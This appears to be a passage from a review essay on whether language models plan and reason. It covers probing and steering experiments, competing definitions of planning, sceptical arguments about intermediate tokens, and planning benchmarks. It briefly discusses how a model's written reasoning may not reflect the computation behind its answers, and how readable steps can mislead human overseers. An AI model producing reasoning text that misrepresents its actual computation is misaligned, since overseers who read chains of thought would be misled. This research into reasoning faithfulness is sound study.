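If two models can be equally accurate while only one relies on its written steps, accuracy can't show whether a model reasons by working through those steps. Planning is similarly hard to establish, because each experiment measured something specific, such as whether a path was valid or whether a rhyme changed under steering, and the researchers needed a further argument to call that "planning".

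### What a left turn leaves open

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have considered both routes and preferred one, used a stored response to that junction, or followed a local rule. An observer sees the same turn in all three cases.

Some systems fall between habit and deliberation. For example, an agent can store a successor representation, a prediction of which places it usually reaches from each junction. If a reward moves, the agent can combine this prediction with the reward's new location and turn the other way without tracing either route. Flexible behavior is evidence against simple habit, but it does not show that the agent looked ahead when it chose.

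Sion separates three claims about such an agent: that it has internal information about possible later states (content), that it performs a computation that builds or updates this information, and that the information causally guides its choice. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. For example, a driver can own a map that shows both roads without having traced either, or can trace both and still turn left out of habit.

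Sion then looked for content about the route not taken. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, read the rules of a small invented graph and chose between two actions. A probe read its hidden state just before the answer and tried to identify a place on the other route. The early attempts ran into difficulties that could affect many probing experiments:

- The original target was always the place with the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it without following any route.
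- With a new target, the probe was right about both graphs in a matched pair only 2 percent of the time. A program that used a few features of the text and the model's choice managed 19.5 percent.
- A better probe reached 69 percent, but each graph had only two places at the relevant distance, one on each route. A control that identified the place on the chosen route and then picked the other one reached 82 percent.

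In the final design, swapping two rules changed which unchosen path led to a reward, but did not change the model's choice or the representations of the candidate places that the probe had to choose between. A decoder with only the choice and those representations would be right half the time. The probe scored 52.1 percent, which is not reliably better, although it identified the continuation of the chosen route 75.6 percent of the time. When the swapped rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' representations could reflect them, the score rose from 52.1 to 70.3 percent.

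The probe's failure is not evidence that Gemma ignored the other route, since another probe might succeed. Sion did not test causal guidance.

### Six tests compared

The experiments on language models and small networks used six kinds of test:

| Test | What success permits one to conclude | Main rival explanation | Experiments that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful behavior | The system can produce this result under these conditions | Habit, a familiar problem, or enough attempts to succeed by luck | RL-trained models on parity and competition mathematics; many base models on couplets |
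| Information readable from hidden states | An earlier state predicts something about later output | The prompt or the regularity of the text gives it away | Rhymes at the line break (Ma and Rui); features of whole responses (Dong and colleagues); coming tokens in Llama 2-Chat (Li and colleagues) |
| Forward causation | An earlier state helps cause a later word or choice | The intervention creates an unnatural state, or changes something the model only looks back at later | Rhyme steering in open models (Maar and colleagues); tool choices, with steering throughout the response (Esakkiraja and colleagues) |
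| Backward causation | The same state also shapes the words that lead to the goal | A shared topic, or a feature that promotes both the earlier and the later word | "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues); "an accountant" in Qwen3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen); less clearly, programs in Gemma 2 2B (Nainani and colleagues) |
| Comparison of alternatives | The system predicts the results of possible actions and chooses accordingly | It has information about several options but does not weigh them | The Sokoban network, in part (Bush and colleagues); no language model's hidden states |
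| Written steps on which the answer depends | The content of the steps affects the answer | The model copies a stated answer, or reacts to a disrupted format | Altered reasoning about anachronisms (Cox and colleagues); decisions about joining a conversation, modestly (Mendi and Bent) |

Some of these tests build on one another. Backward causation requires forward causation, because a state that doesn't help produce "rabbit" can't be a plan for "rabbit". Others are independent. Models solved parity by writing out a count, although a probe could not decode the answer until they reached the last digit. The Claude couplet is good evidence of backward causation, but nobody has shown that the model weighed "rabbit" against "habit" by working out what line each would need. Features for both words were active, which shows that the model represented both words but not that it compared them.

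A failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one because the method may have missed information that was present. Sion therefore required the probe to pass two positive controls before treating its failure on the unchosen route as informative.

### Five meanings of "apparent reasoning"

"Apparent reasoning" can refer to correct answers, to text that resembles reasoning, to steps that follow logically, to steps that influence the answer, or to useful computation in the hidden states. For each meaning, there is a case that satisfies it and fails another:

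| What the researcher measures | A case that has it | What the same case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Qwen2.5 3B after RL to answer puzzles directly | Any written steps |
| The wording of reasoning | Qwen3 4B Base with "Wait" inserted many times | Correct answers |
| Valid steps | Some question-answering models trained on correct steps | A correct final answer |
| Influence of the steps on the answer | Models that followed an inserted mistake about anachronisms | Valid steps |
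| Useful hidden computation | Kimi K2.5 writing dots before it answers | Steps a person can read |

Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a model reasons even when they agree on every measurement. A company choosing a model to write software may care only about correct answers. Someone who wants to check a model's motives by reading its chain of thought needs the written steps to influence the answer and to be legible and reasonably complete.

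### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would have put less weight on the hidden states. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argues that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as having them reliably predicts its behavior. For example, someone playing against a chess computer can predict its next move by asking what a player who wanted to win would do, without knowing anything about the program.

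This does not make everything a planner. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing that wasn't already obvious. Similarly, if a model always adds 2 to its last number, that rule already predicts every output, and attributing a goal to the model would not improve the predictions.

For Dennett, a system that acts as if it had a plan does have one, provided that description still predicts its behavior when circumstances change. The model that learned to open algebra problems with step B is a borderline case, because "it opens with B" and "it wants the right answer" predict the same behavior until someone changes the problem so that B fails.

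In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes a programmer who said a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and useful for predicting play, but no part of the program represented that idea. The tendency came from many rules working together. If some plans in language models arise the same way, a search for a single feature that represents the plan would miss them.

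The usual counterexample is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would be as predictable as an intelligent speaker, yet it would only look things up. Dennett answered that nobody could build it, because there are too many possible conversations. That is a good answer for conversation in general, but it is less helpful for couplets or short programs, where a model could have learned many useful habits.

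### Representations that do the work

Researchers who study mechanisms want to know what produces a model's behavior. Hanna and Ameisen argue that if planning is a mechanism, its definition should make causal claims that experiments can test. Under their definition, a model must represent the goal internally, and that representation must cause it to produce both the goal and a context that suits it.

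Other mechanistic definitions are looser or stricter. Maar and colleagues accept a representation of some property of the goal, such as its sound. Bush and colleagues, in their definition for Sokoban, also require the system to evaluate its possible actions. A model that prepares an "-ight" rhyme could count as planning under Maar's definition, but it would fail the one that requires a particular word and fall well short of Bush's.

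None of these definitions requires a special kind of representation. The "accountant" features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 seem to represent the word whether or not the context involves planning. In a Spanish version of the task, where the model had to choose between "el" and "la", the corresponding features responded to the noun in English, which has no grammatical gender. A feature was part of a plan because of its effect on the earlier word.

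Dennett's view and the mechanistic one conflict less in practice than in principle. Researchers often can't tell a habit from a plan by observing behavior in familiar cases, and knowing the mechanism can help them predict behavior in unfamiliar ones. But if a model kept reaching its goal through new obstacles and researchers found no representation of that goal, Dennett would still call it a planner, while a strict mechanistic researcher would have to withhold judgment.

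### Constant time per token

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". It describes language models as vast, unreliable memories that retrieve something close to a plan, and recommends pairing them with separate programs that check the result.

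Their example is whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the theorem follows, but may never end if it doesn't, so no time limit is enough for every case. A language model asked for a yes-or-no answer spends no longer on a hard case than on an easy one, which suggests that it isn't searching.

The argument is sound for a one-token answer, but it proves less than it seems to. No person or program with a deadline can settle every such question either. Many problems also need only a bounded amount of work. For example, one pass through a model's layers is easily enough to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming.

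Writing tokens also adds computation, because the model runs again for each token and can use the results of earlier runs, as Ran-Milo and colleagues' small transformer did when it wrote out its chains. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), a larger model, QwQ-32B, typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve block-stacking puzzles with disguised names, far more than it needed when the names were ordinary.

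Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply in a footnote and object that a chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. The objection is fair if the question is what a model can do in a single run, but it is not a good reason to deny that the model and its written text can reason together, any more than needing paper for long division shows that a person can't divide.

Maar and colleagues reply that limited planning is still planning. People are generally poor at planning and often underestimate how long a project will take, but they still plan ahead when they speak. Preparing a rhyme takes only modest foresight, and fairly simple programs could write rhymed verse before today's language models existed. This counters the claim that language models cannot plan at all, but leaves open whether they can manage long plans whose parts interfere with one another.

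More computation doesn't help equally with every part of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Two separate abilities explained the scores better than one, though with so few models the division into exactly two is tentative. Larger models and models that reasoned in writing were better at judging which actions are possible and what they lead to, but hardly any better at judging which states are reachable at all or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way. The study also found that the models had information they didn't use, since probes judged whether an answer was valid with 66 percent accuracy, while the models' own judgments were right 50 percent of the time.

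### Whether intermediate text is thought

In a later paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that writing intermediate tokens improves accuracy, but object to reading those tokens as a record of thought. They ask whether the text leads to the solution in a way that a person could check logically, not whether it resembles human thinking.

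Their best evidence comes from transformers trained on mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps that A*, a standard search algorithm, took to solve it, and the resulting path. Because A* follows exact rules, the researchers could check every step the models wrote. They found that whether the steps were valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

They then trained models on swapped examples, in which the search steps belonged to a different maze. Accuracy was high whether the steps were all correct or all swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. RL raised the accuracy of the models trained on swapped steps, but the validity of their steps stayed very low. Yu and colleagues similarly found that rewarding answers in Qwen2.5 3B did not reliably make the written steps matter.

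The length of the text is also a poor measure of effort. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long searches even when the maze had no walls. Kambhampati and colleagues also dispute that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growing responses showed it learning to reason. In their analysis, dividing the final reward equally among a response's tokens itself encourages longer responses.

The swapped mazes show that a model can answer correctly after writing meaningless text, and the text may even help. The extra tokens may give the model room to compute in its hidden states, as the row of dots did for Kimi K2.5. If so, the sceptics are right about the text but wrong to suggest that little reasoning takes place. But the maze models were small and trained only on mazes. In larger models, misleading steps often changed the answer, so the content of the text matters at least some of the time.

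They go too far in arguing that when R1-Zero writes "aha", nothing has changed inside it except that its input now contains one more token. The hidden states that led to "aha" may have represented an error in the previous line. Kou and colleagues found that, after RL, Olmo 3's use of words like "wait" better distinguished errors from correct steps. Such a word can reflect something the model has computed, even if the word doesn't express surprise.

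Kambhampati and colleagues report that, in an experiment with people who couldn't check a model's answers themselves, showing them the intermediate text or a summary of it made them trust the answers more, whether or not the answers were correct.

### Planning benchmarks, then and now

Sceptics once based their case mainly on poor scores. PlanBench, a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes Blocksworld, in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 such problems without an example to follow. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with misleading ones, it solved none. Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, so Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving familiar plans.

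Those scores are now out of date. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent without assistance on four PlanBench tests, including two with disguised names. PlanBench problems are small, with at most five blocks and 16 moves in Blocksworld.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with a program. The models could not use tools. The table gives the number of tasks each system solved, with ordinary names and with random strings in their place:

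| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 to training for reasoning. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in ways that OpenAI has not fully described, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

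Gemini's score with random names is strong evidence against simple retrieval. In its written reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

The scores don't show how the models found their plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. This method is reliable and requires careful tracking of the blocks, but little comparison of alternatives. Gemini did worse than the planning program on Sokoban, where one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. It solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the program solved 22. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) argues that Blocksworld has the same structure as the star graphs on which Bachmann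 and Nagarajan's small models failed. Those models had to name the right first step immediately, whereas Gemini could write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that reasoning models failed completely once puzzles became complex enough. They used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

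Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written thinking, and DeepSeek R1 with V3, which shares its base model. The models did as well or better without long reasoning on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on moderately hard ones, and on the hardest puzzles every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

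Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found a clear error in the River Crossing test, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under certain restrictions. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but models were given a score of zero for not solving it. Lawsen also argued that models cut long lists of moves short. When asked instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. These tests were only preliminary, however, and the models could have memorized a program for such a famous puzzle.

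Output limits can't explain the whole failure. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, and the models could write 64,000. Small errors explain it better. A model that got 99 percent of its moves right would complete the 31 moves for five disks 73 percent of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks just 8 percent. This doesn't fit everything, since Claude went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

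Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few moves at a time so that the model didn't have to give one long answer, but it still struggled with Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to cross. The length of the solution was therefore a poor guide to how hard a puzzle was for the model.

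The surviving result is that 2025 models were unreliable at carrying out long procedures. This doesn't show that they lacked plans, because a system can represent its goal and still make a mistake on move 90.

### Proofs of open problems

In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on October 6, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving the hardest problems in the class NP. Aaronson also reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction.

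Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the model can't have retrieved a finished proof, and the result shows that AI can produce original and correct arguments. But a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however the system found it. The system might have represented the main construction before writing the steps that led to it, discovered it by trying and rejecting ideas in its written reasoning, or generated many attempts and kept one that passed. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need the failed attempts and the intermediate text. To test for hidden planning, they would also have to intervene on the model while it worked.
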